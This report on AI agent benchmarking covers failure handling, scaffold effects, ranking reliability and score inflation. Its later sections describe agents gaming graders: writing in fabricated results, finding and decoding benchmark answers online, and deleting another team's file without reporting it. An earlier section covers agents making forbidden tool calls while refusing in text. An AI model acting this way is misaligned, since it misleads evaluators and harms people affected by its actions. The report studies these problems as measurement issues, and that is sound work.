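A reporting rule has to deal with missing grades and many other events, such as a browser crash, a run that exceeds its budget, or unreadable output from a grader model. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined how 50 widely used code repositories handle such events. It selected repositories that calculate a benchmark score or training result themselves, and reviewed their code as it stood in April 2026.

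None of the 50 reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. Nine recorded failures somewhere else, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and 11 let serious failures alter the score unnoticed. (These add up to 51 because one repository has two scoring methods that handle failures differently.)

The repositories differ in how they count runs or answers that produce no usable result. If the test container times out on a SWE-bench task, the official software counts a failure and keeps the task in the total. SWE-agent removes runs that crash or exceed their cost limit from the file it submits, so the total shrinks. FastChat, the software behind the chatbot test MT-Bench, uses a model to rate each answer. If it can't read the rating, it stores −1 and later leaves that answer out of the average. If one chatbot's answers lead to unreadable ratings more often, its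 average will cover fewer questions than its rivals' averages.

The result is strong evidence about well-known tools, though the sample wasn't random. It also depends on a strict test. Inspect AI reports errors by default, but many users switch to a setting that lets the run continue after an error, and the final score then doesn't include a count of what failed.

Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies in how tools report success, cost or time. For one request to an Anthropic model, one convention gives 260,421 input tokens and another gives 130,213, because only the first includes text that Anthropic had already stored from an earlier request. When a task is retried, SWE-agent adds up the cost of every attempt, while mini-swe-agent counts only the last.

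The abstract describes all 37 cases as having "fixed evidence", which is too strong. By the paper's own classification, only five re-score the same output, and four of those concern costs or tokens. The fifth is a 15.6-point gap on SWE-bench Verified between SWE-agent and Agentless, two different agents that wrote different code. The largest gap in task success, up to 24.6 points, comes from changing the prompt, which changes what the model reads before it answers.

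### The same outputs under different rules

In a separate experiment in *Rollout Cards*, Masters and colleagues kept the outputs fixed. They rescored published answers, code and logs under other rules that people already use.

| Benchmark | What changed | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Evaluation code | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | How the software extracts the answer | 1.0 point |
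| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Whether missing submissions count as failures | 2.3 points |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a model as grader | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Final database or list of tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | What counts as a pass | 20.9 points |

The SWE-bench row covers the gap between SWE-agent and Agentless discussed earlier. SWE-agent submitted no code for 50 of 500 tasks, and Agentless for only 4. Excluding those tasks raises SWE-agent's score by 11% (500/450) and Agentless's by less than 1%. Agentless's lead shrinks from 15.6 to 13.3 points, so most of it remains.

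The 20.9-point gap on MLE-Bench is the least surprising result. An agent passes 34.2% of the contests if it only has to beat the median human entry and 13.3% if it has to win a gold medal. These are different achievements, and clearly labelling each score with its pass threshold would prevent any confusion.

τ-bench is the more worrying case, because both rules claim to measure whether the agent did its job. One compares the final database with the correct one, and the others compare the agent's tool calls with a reference list. An agent that looks up the same reservation twice before changing it could pass the first test and fail a strict version of the second. The choice reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the airline, the database is a better guide to whether the traveller got the right flight, but the list of calls could reveal that the agent skipped a required confirmation.

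Masters and colleagues conclude that the reporting rule has a larger effect on more complex tasks. The table is consistent with this, but it covers only six benchmarks, and the largest effect comes from redefining success.

### Polite refusals and forbidden tool calls

A reporting rule can also leave out the part of a rollout that matters most. GAP, a dataset of agents' responses to harmful requests, has separate safety labels for the agent's text and its tool calls. Masters and colleagues found that in 1,002 of the 4,855 responses with safe text (20.6%), the agent still made a forbidden tool call. In 997 of those 1,002 responses, the agent openly refused the request in its text.

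A safety score based on text alone would count all 1,002 cases as safe. A booking agent could fail in the same way by telling a caller it can't reveal another passenger's details while looking them up. The caller would get a proper refusal, and only the log of tool calls would show the lookup.

The figure comes from requests meant to provoke bad behaviour, so it isn't an estimate for agents in ordinary use. GAP also lacks the full environment behind each call, which makes it hard to tell how much harm the calls would have done. Masters and colleagues present the comparison as a new question for old data. That seems overstated, since the paper that introduced GAP already has "Text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety" in its title. But the labels show why tool calls are worth keeping.

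Researchers can also use logs to study questions further from the logs' original purpose. In MAESTRO, a collection of logs from teams of agents, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run used 11,586, a difference that a table of success rates would not show. The extra work may have caused some failures, or harder tasks may have led to both more work and more failures.

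### What a rollout card stores

To preserve such evidence, Masters and colleagues propose the *rollout card*, a package of files that accompanies a published score. It holds the task, the messages, the tool calls and their results, changes to the environment, times, failures and any files the agent produced. Separate entries record which agent acted and how subtasks depended on each other. The main logs are append-only, so software can add a correction but can't erase the original entry.

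The card also lists each reporting rule behind a published score, with its version and settings. Each rule comes with a *drops manifest*, a record of what the calculation used and what it left out. For the version of Booking Assistant's score that left out crashed runs, the manifest would look roughly like this:

- Read: the final database and the agent's closing message.
- Excluded: 4 of 50 rollouts, because the reservation system crashed.
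- Ignored: the order of tool calls, the time taken and any confirmation from the traveller.

With the four rollouts still in the card, a reader could count them as failures instead. A manifest for a text-only safety score would have to list tool calls among the ignored data, which would warn readers about cases like those in GAP.

Software can fill in part of the manifest by logging which fields the scoring program opens. The publisher has to describe subtler losses, and may forget or deliberately omit some. A card can also contain errors. One built from HAL's stored action lists would have attributed the grader's actions to the agent, as HAL did.

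### Cheap checks

The simplest remedy is to publish the share of rollouts that the grader scored. If HAL had put "51% graded" beside the Generalist's 30%, readers could have worked out that the true score was between 30% and 79%, and that the table therefore couldn't establish the right ranking.

For costs, Liu recommends either adding up only top-level calls or counting each response once by its identifier. Liu also recommends printing the ratio of the all-layer total to the top-layer total, because a ratio of exactly two would suggest double counting. These steps don't determine how to count stored text or retries, so a cost column still needs a stated rule.

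Each logged action should also carry a label for who took it: the agent, the simulated customer or the grader. Running the reference solution in a separate copy of the environment would be safer still, because the grader then couldn't write to the agent's list. Liu says all of these changes need only a few lines of code.

If maintainers stay with an old grader version, they keep its known mistakes, but if they adopt a new one, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones unless someone regrades the rollouts. Liu proposes that every score be published with its grader version, that maintainers publish a task-by-task list of changes after regrading, and that the regrading command stop when too many replayed calls give unexpected results. The last rule would have stopped the telecom regrade before it produced a score. Where regrading isn't practical, results from different grader versions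 should go in separate tables. τ²-bench now has separate tables for results from before and after version 2.0, though each table has fewer models as a result.

### What it costs to keep rollouts

This regrading requires saved rollouts, and storage is rarely a good reason to delete them. In the datasets that Masters and colleagues released, a τ-bench rollout takes up about 91 kilobytes and a MAESTRO run about 4 megabytes. At those sizes, all of HAL's 26,597 rollouts would take up between 2.4 and 107 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and storing them would cost far less than repeating the runs.

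Privacy is a bigger obstacle. τ-bench's customers are fictional, but an airline's own logs contain real names, journeys and payments. A rollout card can mark data as removed or restricted and give the reason, but every removal limits what a later grader can check. Without card numbers, for example, nobody can verify that the agent charged the right card. The airline could preserve that check by replacing each number with a consistent code, but the conversation might still identify the traveller.

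Licences can also prevent a complete release. Masters and colleagues reanalysed four collections, including GAP and MAESTRO, and publish their derived records but not the full original datasets. Readers who need the original tasks have to get them from their publishers, and regrading may be impossible if a publisher withdraws them.

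## Does a leaderboard rank the model or the whole agent?

Each row of an agent leaderboard is normally a score for one model in one scaffold, so the table ranks whole agents. Readers often use it to decide which model is better, but even scores that are strong evidence about agents can be weak evidence for that, because a model that leads in one scaffold may trail in another.

### Scaffolds that suit one model better than another

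Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five recent models in each of four scaffolds. One of their three benchmarks was a set of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table shows how many of these tasks each of two models solved.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
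| PI | 19 | 38 |

A leaderboard that used only OpenHands would put Claude ahead by 8 points, and one that used only PI would put GPT ahead by 30. Claude's lead could easily be luck, since its standard error is about 9 points. The 38-point swing between the two scaffolds is about three times its own standard error, so the choice of scaffold almost certainly affects the comparison, even if Claude isn't really better with any scaffold.

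The logs contain some possible reasons. PI sets no time limit on commands, which suits GPT-6 Astra because the model sets its own limits on most of them. Across all models, 34 runs in PI hung on a final command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action. It stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi K3 had its best results in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks.

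A model doesn't always score highest in its own company's scaffold. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT didn't score highest in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, on any of them. Costs also varied by scaffold. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 60% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task.

Batzner and colleagues found similar patterns in the Every Eval Ever database. On CocoaBench, a test of general digital agents, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% in both Codex and OpenClaw, but a task cost about $0.70 in Codex and $1.00 in OpenClaw. In a third scaffold, Cocoa Agent, it scored 36.6% at $2.30 per task. In the database's CORE-Bench Hard records, which come from HAL, one scaffold helped a model but apparently hurt its predecessor.

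| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% for $332 | 77.8% for $87 |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% for $412 | 42.2% for $169 |

Claude Code's 36-point advantage with Opus 4.5 is too large to plausibly be luck. Its 9-point disadvantage with Opus 4.1 is a difference of four tasks out of 45 and could be chance. The costs are less certain, because Liu found that HAL had doubled some of them but doesn't say which of these four are affected. If HAL doubled only the CORE-Agent figures, Claude Code would be the more expensive scaffold for both models.

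Scaffolds matter less on average than these cases suggest. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in two scaffolds each on 54 benchmarks. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. But their models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which made the gap between models large. A scaffold can also change which model wins even if its average effect is zero, for example by adding 20 points to one model's score and taking 20 from another's.

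Chance also affects scores, which makes the scaffold's effect harder to measure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points on 15 τ-bench tasks. That is a difference of four tasks, and the paper estimates the noise in a single run at about two tasks. On coding tasks, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same agent. They did find real effects in particular pairings, but the direction depended on the model.

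### Signal and noise in a ranking

*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, by Hardy, Azam and colleagues, estimates how much such effects weaken a ranking. It uses *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements of human behaviour. The theory splits the variance in scores, a measure of their spread, by cause. *Reliability* is the variance due to the thing being ranked, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from other causes that can change its rank. It runs from 0, where the ranking is all noise, to 1, where a repeat with new tasks and scaffolds would give the same order.

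For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the formula is

σ²M / (σ²M + σ²IM/n_i + σ²MA/n_a + σ²e/(n_i·n_a))

- σ²M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds.
- σ²IM is the variance from models being better at some tasks than at others.
- σ²MA is the variance from models working better in some scaffolds than in others.
- σ²e is the variance that remains, including chance in a single attempt.
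- n_i is the number of tasks, and n_a is the number of scaffolds in which each model attempts them.

A task that is equally hard for every model doesn't appear in the formula, because it lowers all the scores without changing their order. The same goes for a scaffold that is equally bad for every model.

Hardy and colleagues calculate the variances on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. This scale suits pass-or-fail results. By convention, σ²e on this scale is π²/3, or about 3.29.

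Suppose the other variances are σ²M = 1, σ²IM = 1 and σ²MA = 0.5. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is

1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100) ≈ 0.77

Other designs give these results:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Rollouts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 17 | 6 | 102 | 0.85 |
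| 50 | 6 | 300 | 0.90 |

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain n_i, the number of tasks. With two scaffolds, the term for model–scaffold fit stays at 0.25 however many tasks there are, so reliability can't exceed 1/1.25, or 0.80. Six scaffolds reduce that term to about 0.08 and, even with only 17 tasks, give a more reliable ranking than two scaffolds with unlimited tasks. But someone has to build or adapt the four additional scaffolds, which may cost more than the extra rollouts.

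In a ranking of whole agents, a good fit between model and scaffold is part of what the buyer gets, so it counts as signal:

(σ²M + σ²A + σ²MA) / (σ²M + σ²A + σ²MA + (σ²IM + σ²IA + σ²e)/n_i)

Here σ²A is the variance between scaffolds' average scores, and σ²IA is the variance from scaffolds being better at some tasks than at others. If both are 1, fifty tasks give a reliability of 2.5 / (2.5 + 5.29/50), or 0.96. The same test would therefore rank agents much more reliably than models.

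### Results for HAL's nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 HAL rollouts, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted a model with different reasoning settings as different models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Whole agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
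| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for whole agents, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, Online Mind2Web would rank two randomly chosen agents in the right order about 95% of the time, but two randomly chosen models only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

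The number of tasks explains little of the difference in how reliably these benchmarks rank models. Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks and the least reliable model ranking, while CORE-Bench Hard has 45 and the most reliable. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, with the largest gain on the airline benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues had already noticed that Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which likely explains Online Mind2Web's low reliability.

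The reliability figures for models appear to describe a ranking from a single scaffold. Hardy and colleagues' published variance estimates roughly reproduce the figures with one scaffold (n_a = 1), but give much higher values with two or three. This strengthens the case for more scaffolds. By the formula, testing every model in six scaffolds like the existing ones would raise Online Mind2Web's reliability from 0.15 to about 0.5, while adding any number of tasks would barely change it.

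Hardy and colleagues also estimate *inter-scaffold reliability*, which is how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. Their estimate is 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) and 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (0.004 to 0.577). Reliability almost certainly differs between the two benchmarks, but on Online Mind2Web it could be anywhere from almost zero to moderate.

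### Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks

Using a single benchmark to judge models' general ability as agents adds another source of noise, because some models are especially good at that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Most of the gain comes from averaging out these advantages. In their combined analysis, the variance between models is about 0.61, and the variance from model–scaffold fit is 0.13. A further 0.57 comes from advantages that apply to only one benchmark. If task-level noise is ignored, one benchmark and one scaffold give

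0.61 / (0.61 + 0.13 + 0.57) ≈ 0.47

With nine benchmarks, the last term falls to 0.57/9, and the result is about 0.76. Task-level noise lowers both figures slightly.

A broader test can also be cheaper. Hardy and colleagues put the full set of HAL runs at over $47,000. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, or 83% less, and give a projected reliability of 0.71. They used the prices on HAL's site, so the dollar amounts may include costs that HAL counted twice. The percentage saved is probably less affected.

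They also drew random samples of 15 tasks per benchmark and compared the resulting rankings with the full one. The correlation averaged 0.93, and the same model came first in 83% of samples. But models moved by about four places on average, so a small sample is better for identifying the strong models than for ordering them. This check can't reveal errors in the full ranking.

### Few scaffolds and similar models

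The formula treats the scaffolds as a sample from a larger population of similar ones. But HAL used only two or three per benchmark, and developers often designed them for that benchmark. A team that adds a very different scaffold may therefore find more or less disagreement than the estimates suggest.

Reliability also depends on which models are in the ranking. If they are all about equally good, σ²M is small and even an excellent benchmark will rank them unreliably, though it could easily separate a strong model from a weak one. The figures in the table therefore apply only to the models on HAL, most of which are now old, and a new group would need new calculations.

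A reliable ranking doesn't make the scores themselves reliable. If a new scaffold lowers every model's score by 10 points, the order stays the same, but a model could drop below a safety threshold or a buyer's minimum. Hardy and colleagues find that HAL's data contain too little signal to use the scores reliably as absolute numbers.

The model estimates were checked against rankings on four outside benchmarks, with HAL's closely related benchmark left out where there was one. On average, the estimates put about 89% of model pairs in the same order as the outside rankings, compared with about 73% for simple average scores. The estimates did better on all four benchmarks, which is encouraging, but three of the comparisons covered only six or seven models, and the 95% intervals for the improvement all included zero.

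### Could HAL's grading errors affect these results?

The airline figures include the Generalist's ungraded rollouts and results from the Few-Shot scaffold, which HAL had withdrawn because its examples contained test tasks. Both faults could make models seem to fit some scaffolds better than they do.

The ungraded rollouts lowered some models' scores far more than others'. Across the nine models that ran in both scaffolds, the correlation between Generalist and Tool-Calling scores is about 0.59 as published and about 0.78 with Liu's corrections. The grading fault therefore made the models' results look less consistent between the two scaffolds than they were, and the airline benchmark's 0.572 for models may be too low. Nine models are too few to say by how much, and the leaked examples in Few-Shot could have separately distorted the 0.572 figure.

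For whole agents, the same fault can produce a ranking that is reliable but wrong. The Generalist would keep losing points on new tasks as long as the grader skipped its rollouts, and the formula would count that consistent loss as a real difference between agents.

The combined result for nine benchmarks is probably safer. Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis leaving out one benchmark at a time, and the results were mostly stable. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which separates the models best, changed them most. But the Generalist is the only scaffold that connects eight of the nine benchmarks, so an undiscovered fault in its results on other benchmarks could matter more. Neither Liu nor Hardy and colleagues reran the analysis with corrected grades, so the size of the effect is unknown.

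### Which ranking to use

An airline buying a finished booking agent should want a ranking of whole agents, because it will get the model and scaffold together and how much each contributes to the result doesn't matter to it. It should still check that the tested version is the one on sale and that the tasks resemble its own. A general ranking of models could lead it to the wrong product, as would happen to a buyer who chose Claude Opus 5 in PI.

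A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method produces better models should want a ranking of models, which requires testing each model in several scaffolds. So should a government that wants to know what a model could do when people build their own scaffolds for it, although it may care about the model's performance in the best scaffold rather than its average across scaffolds.

An airline that already has a scaffold and wants to replace the model inside it needs to compare models in that scaffold. Neither kind of general ranking can replace the airline's own test.

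*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) discusses a "locked-harness protocol", in which testers put every model in the same scaffold so that none wins just because it had better software. The scaffold can halve a model's score, as it did on SWE-bench Verified Mini, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the Generalist. But a common scaffold still suits some models better than others, and in Li and colleagues' tests the choice between OpenHands and PI would have decided whether Claude or GPT came first. It would be better to test every model in several common scaffolds and give a separate ranking for each.

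### Showing the uncertainty of a rank

A numbered list doesn't show how uncertain the order is. Hardy and colleagues calculated the range of plausible ranks for each model and found that, for many neighbouring pairs, the chance of either order was close to 50%. Adjusting for tasks and scaffolds also moved some models from one quarter of the table to another.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) is a good example of how to present such results. It tested four models on banking conduct rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came first in a scaffold with a reviewer, at 93.6%, and last in one that made the agent search for the policy, at 82.1%. The paper prints an interval beside each score. Because the intervals of neighbouring models overlap, it treats the changes in rank as a warning about tests with one scaffold rather than an exact order.

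A registry could replace "rank 4" with "rank 4, plausible range 2 to 9". To get this range for whole agents on one benchmark, it could resample the full set of tasks with replacement a thousand times, recalculate the ranking each time, and publish the middle 95% of each agent's ranks. It could also publish the chance that one agent is better than another. Booking Assistant had 31 successes out of 50 and its rival had 27, so the chance that Booking Assistant is better is about 79%, assuming independent attempts and no earlier evidence about either agent. Many buyers would reasonably treat the two as tied and choose the cheaper one.

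For AI models, drawing new tasks isn't enough, because the resulting range would leave out the effect of the scaffold. The registry would need a statistical model like Hardy and colleagues', and should mark AI models that have run in only one scaffold. It would also need a record of which scaffold produced each score, and Every Eval Ever has no standard field for that.

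## Can developers or agents inflate the scores?

The 79% chance that Booking Assistant is better than its rival depends on each airline having tested one agent once and published the result. Suppose that Booking Assistant's 31 successes out of 50 were the best of ten runs, and the rival's 27 came from its only run. Booking Assistant's true success rate would then be about 51%, below the rival's 54%, and neither result record would show it.

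A score can rise in three ways without the agent improving. The developer can choose which results to submit, the agent can see the test tasks or their answers beforehand, in training or on the web, or it can satisfy the grader during the test without completing the task. None of these requires bad intent.

### The best of ten runs

Suppose a developer builds ten variants of an agent, each with a true success rate of 62%, and tests each once. The test has noise of 2 points, which means that a variant's score has a standard deviation of 2 points around 62%. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true level:

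62 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 65

The developer submits 65%, about 3 points too high, although every one of the ten tests was fair.

An agent benchmark would need about 590 tasks to get its noise down to 2 points, which is low for this kind of benchmark. With 50 tasks, the noise is about 6.9 points.

| Variants tested | Average gain with 590 tasks | Average gain with 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 3.9 points |
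| 3 | 1.7 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 10.6 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points | 15.4 points |

Real variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. If the variants' true success rates also had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten on the larger benchmark would score about 4.4 points above the average variant. Half of that gain would come from luck and half from picking a better agent.

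### Private tests in Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence on selective submission is about Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million votes with data on 243 models from 42 providers. They found that companies could test several unreleased models on the site at once and didn't have to publish all the scores. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

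Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. As an experiment, they used this access to submit two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The operator, Arena, disputes much of this. It says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider may submit as many variants as the system can handle. It also points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can choose to publish the higher-scoring copy still benefits from that noise.

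The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. The paper's simulation doesn't settle this, because the paper gives two different results: about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that the simulation mixes lucky variants with better ones. This criticism is fair, since helping a company find its best model is a legitimate use of a test. Arena's own analysis puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

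The experiment with identical copies suggests a gain of similar size. The margins of error were about ±20 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points by chance. That is enough to pass several close rivals, but not enough to move a weak model to the top.

Arena says that the lucky gain fades as new people vote. If more than 10 models had been tested in parallel, it planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had 2,000 new votes. This helps, but if the score pools 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about three-fifths of the gain remains. Basing the score only on the new votes would remove the gain entirely.

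The ranked model may also differ from the released one. In April 2025 the operator said that Meta's ranked Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, the operator stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that this does not address the main problem, which is that companies can submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best.

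The study covers chatbots and human votes, so it applies to agent registries only by analogy. Agent scores are probably more exposed to selection. A company needs the site's cooperation to collect Arena votes, but it can run a public agent benchmark on its own computers as often as it can afford, and nobody else sees the runs. A published agent score also seldom receives new data, so a lucky result stands. The main limit on repeated runs is their cost. At HAL's average prices, ten runs of Online Mind2Web would cost more than $4,500, but ten runs of ScienceAgentBench only about $130.

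### Tasks that the agent has met before

Access to a test also helps a developer train for it. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. The copy trained with none won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on 500 Arena-style prompts, while the copy that got 70% of its training data from the site won 49.9%. The second copy scored slightly lower on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Arena objects that a language model judged these comparisons, not people, so the gain on the real site could be smaller. Still, training on Arena data clearly helped on this test, and helped much less, if at all, elsewhere.

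Public agent benchmarks allow more than practice, because the tasks, and often the answers, are on the web. SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, whose published code includes the human-written fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create, and asked other developers to stop too.

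OpenAI gave two reasons, the first being flaws in the tests that grade each fix. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

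The second reason is exposure to the tasks in training. OpenAI had one model question three others about the tasks: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For at least some tasks, each reproduced the human-written fix or word-for-word details of the task. The questioning model had the solutions, so it could have revealed something, although another model checked for this. Gemini's answers are hard to explain as the result of such a leak, because it recited details of the task and the fix when it had only the task's identifier. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description didn't ask for.

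This is good evidence that the models had seen parts of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. The gain may differ between companies, which would affect the ranking as well as the scores.

SWE-bench's Verified leaderboard is still online and accepts many kinds of coding system, from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. SWE-bench also runs models in one minimal scaffold to compare them more directly. Neither a common scaffold nor any submission rule can remove what a model memorised in training. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning produced fewer and milder signs of exposure, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

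Test tasks can also leak through the scaffold. HAL withdrew its airline results for the Few-Shot scaffold, whose examples included test tasks. That scaffold came from τ-bench's official code, so anyone else who used it would have had the same unearned help, even with a model trained before the benchmark existed. A model's training date is therefore not enough to rule out exposure.

An agent with web access can find the answers during the test. HAL's team searched the logs of roughly 400 AssistantBench rollouts and found eight cases in which an agent located a correct answer in the published dataset or a research paper. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination", meaning that the agent uses information the test's designers didn't intend it to have and a realistic setting wouldn't provide.

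Released logs are another source of answers, because they contain the tasks, successful solutions and, in HAL's airline records, the grader's reference actions. HAL's encryption probably keeps the tasks out of ordinary training data, since a web crawler that copies the files won't run the public decryption script. It may not stop an agent that looks for the answers. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an Anthropic case in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them.

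### Public tasks or hidden ones

Hidden tasks prevent most of these leaks. AssistantBench and GAIA, a test of web search and reasoning, both have private task sets for their official leaderboards. HAL used their public tasks, but its team planned to move to the private ones.

Secret benchmarks are harder for outsiders to check. Liu found HAL's grading errors in public logs, and OpenAI's reviewers could examine the faulty coding tests because the tests were public. Developers would also have to trust the benchmark's operator not to show the tasks to a rival.

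Hidden test tasks are also not fully secret when the model runs on its developer's computers. Singh and colleagues note that companies that serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt the site sends them. Similarly, after one run of a hidden agent benchmark, the model's developer could have a copy of every task, unless it has agreed not to store or use them.

As a reasonable compromise, a registry can write two sets of tasks of equal difficulty. It publishes one set with its grader and full logs, so that outsiders can look for errors, and keeps the other hidden for official scores. It regularly replaces the hidden set and publishes the old one. If an agent does much better on the public set, earlier exposure to those tasks is a likely cause. The comparison needs many tasks, though. With 50 in each set and a success rate of 62%, the standard error of the gap is almost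 10 points, so only severe leakage would be detectable.

### Shortcuts during the test

An agent that has never seen a task can still pass it without doing the work, if the grader checks only part of what matters. On HAL's CORE-Bench and SciCode, for example, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that wrote in plausible results instead of computing them. If an agent honestly solves a share s of the tasks and turns a share h of its failures into false passes, its score is

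s + (1 − s) · h

An agent that solves 62% of the tasks and fakes one in five of the rest would score about 70%.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

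Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating, according to Faisal: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent did free the space, so a grader that measured only free space would have measured it correctly. The cheating rate therefore can't be read as the share of a model's passes that are false, or subtracted from its score on another benchmark.

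The gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be noise, but the order of models with similar rates is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public ones itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the tasks and on how cheating is defined. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. This definition is close to Gray Swan's third category but puts less emphasis on spoiling the task's purpose. MIRI cites a report by the evaluation group METR in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding benchmark. A registry that publishes a cheating rate should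 therefore include the definition and test version.

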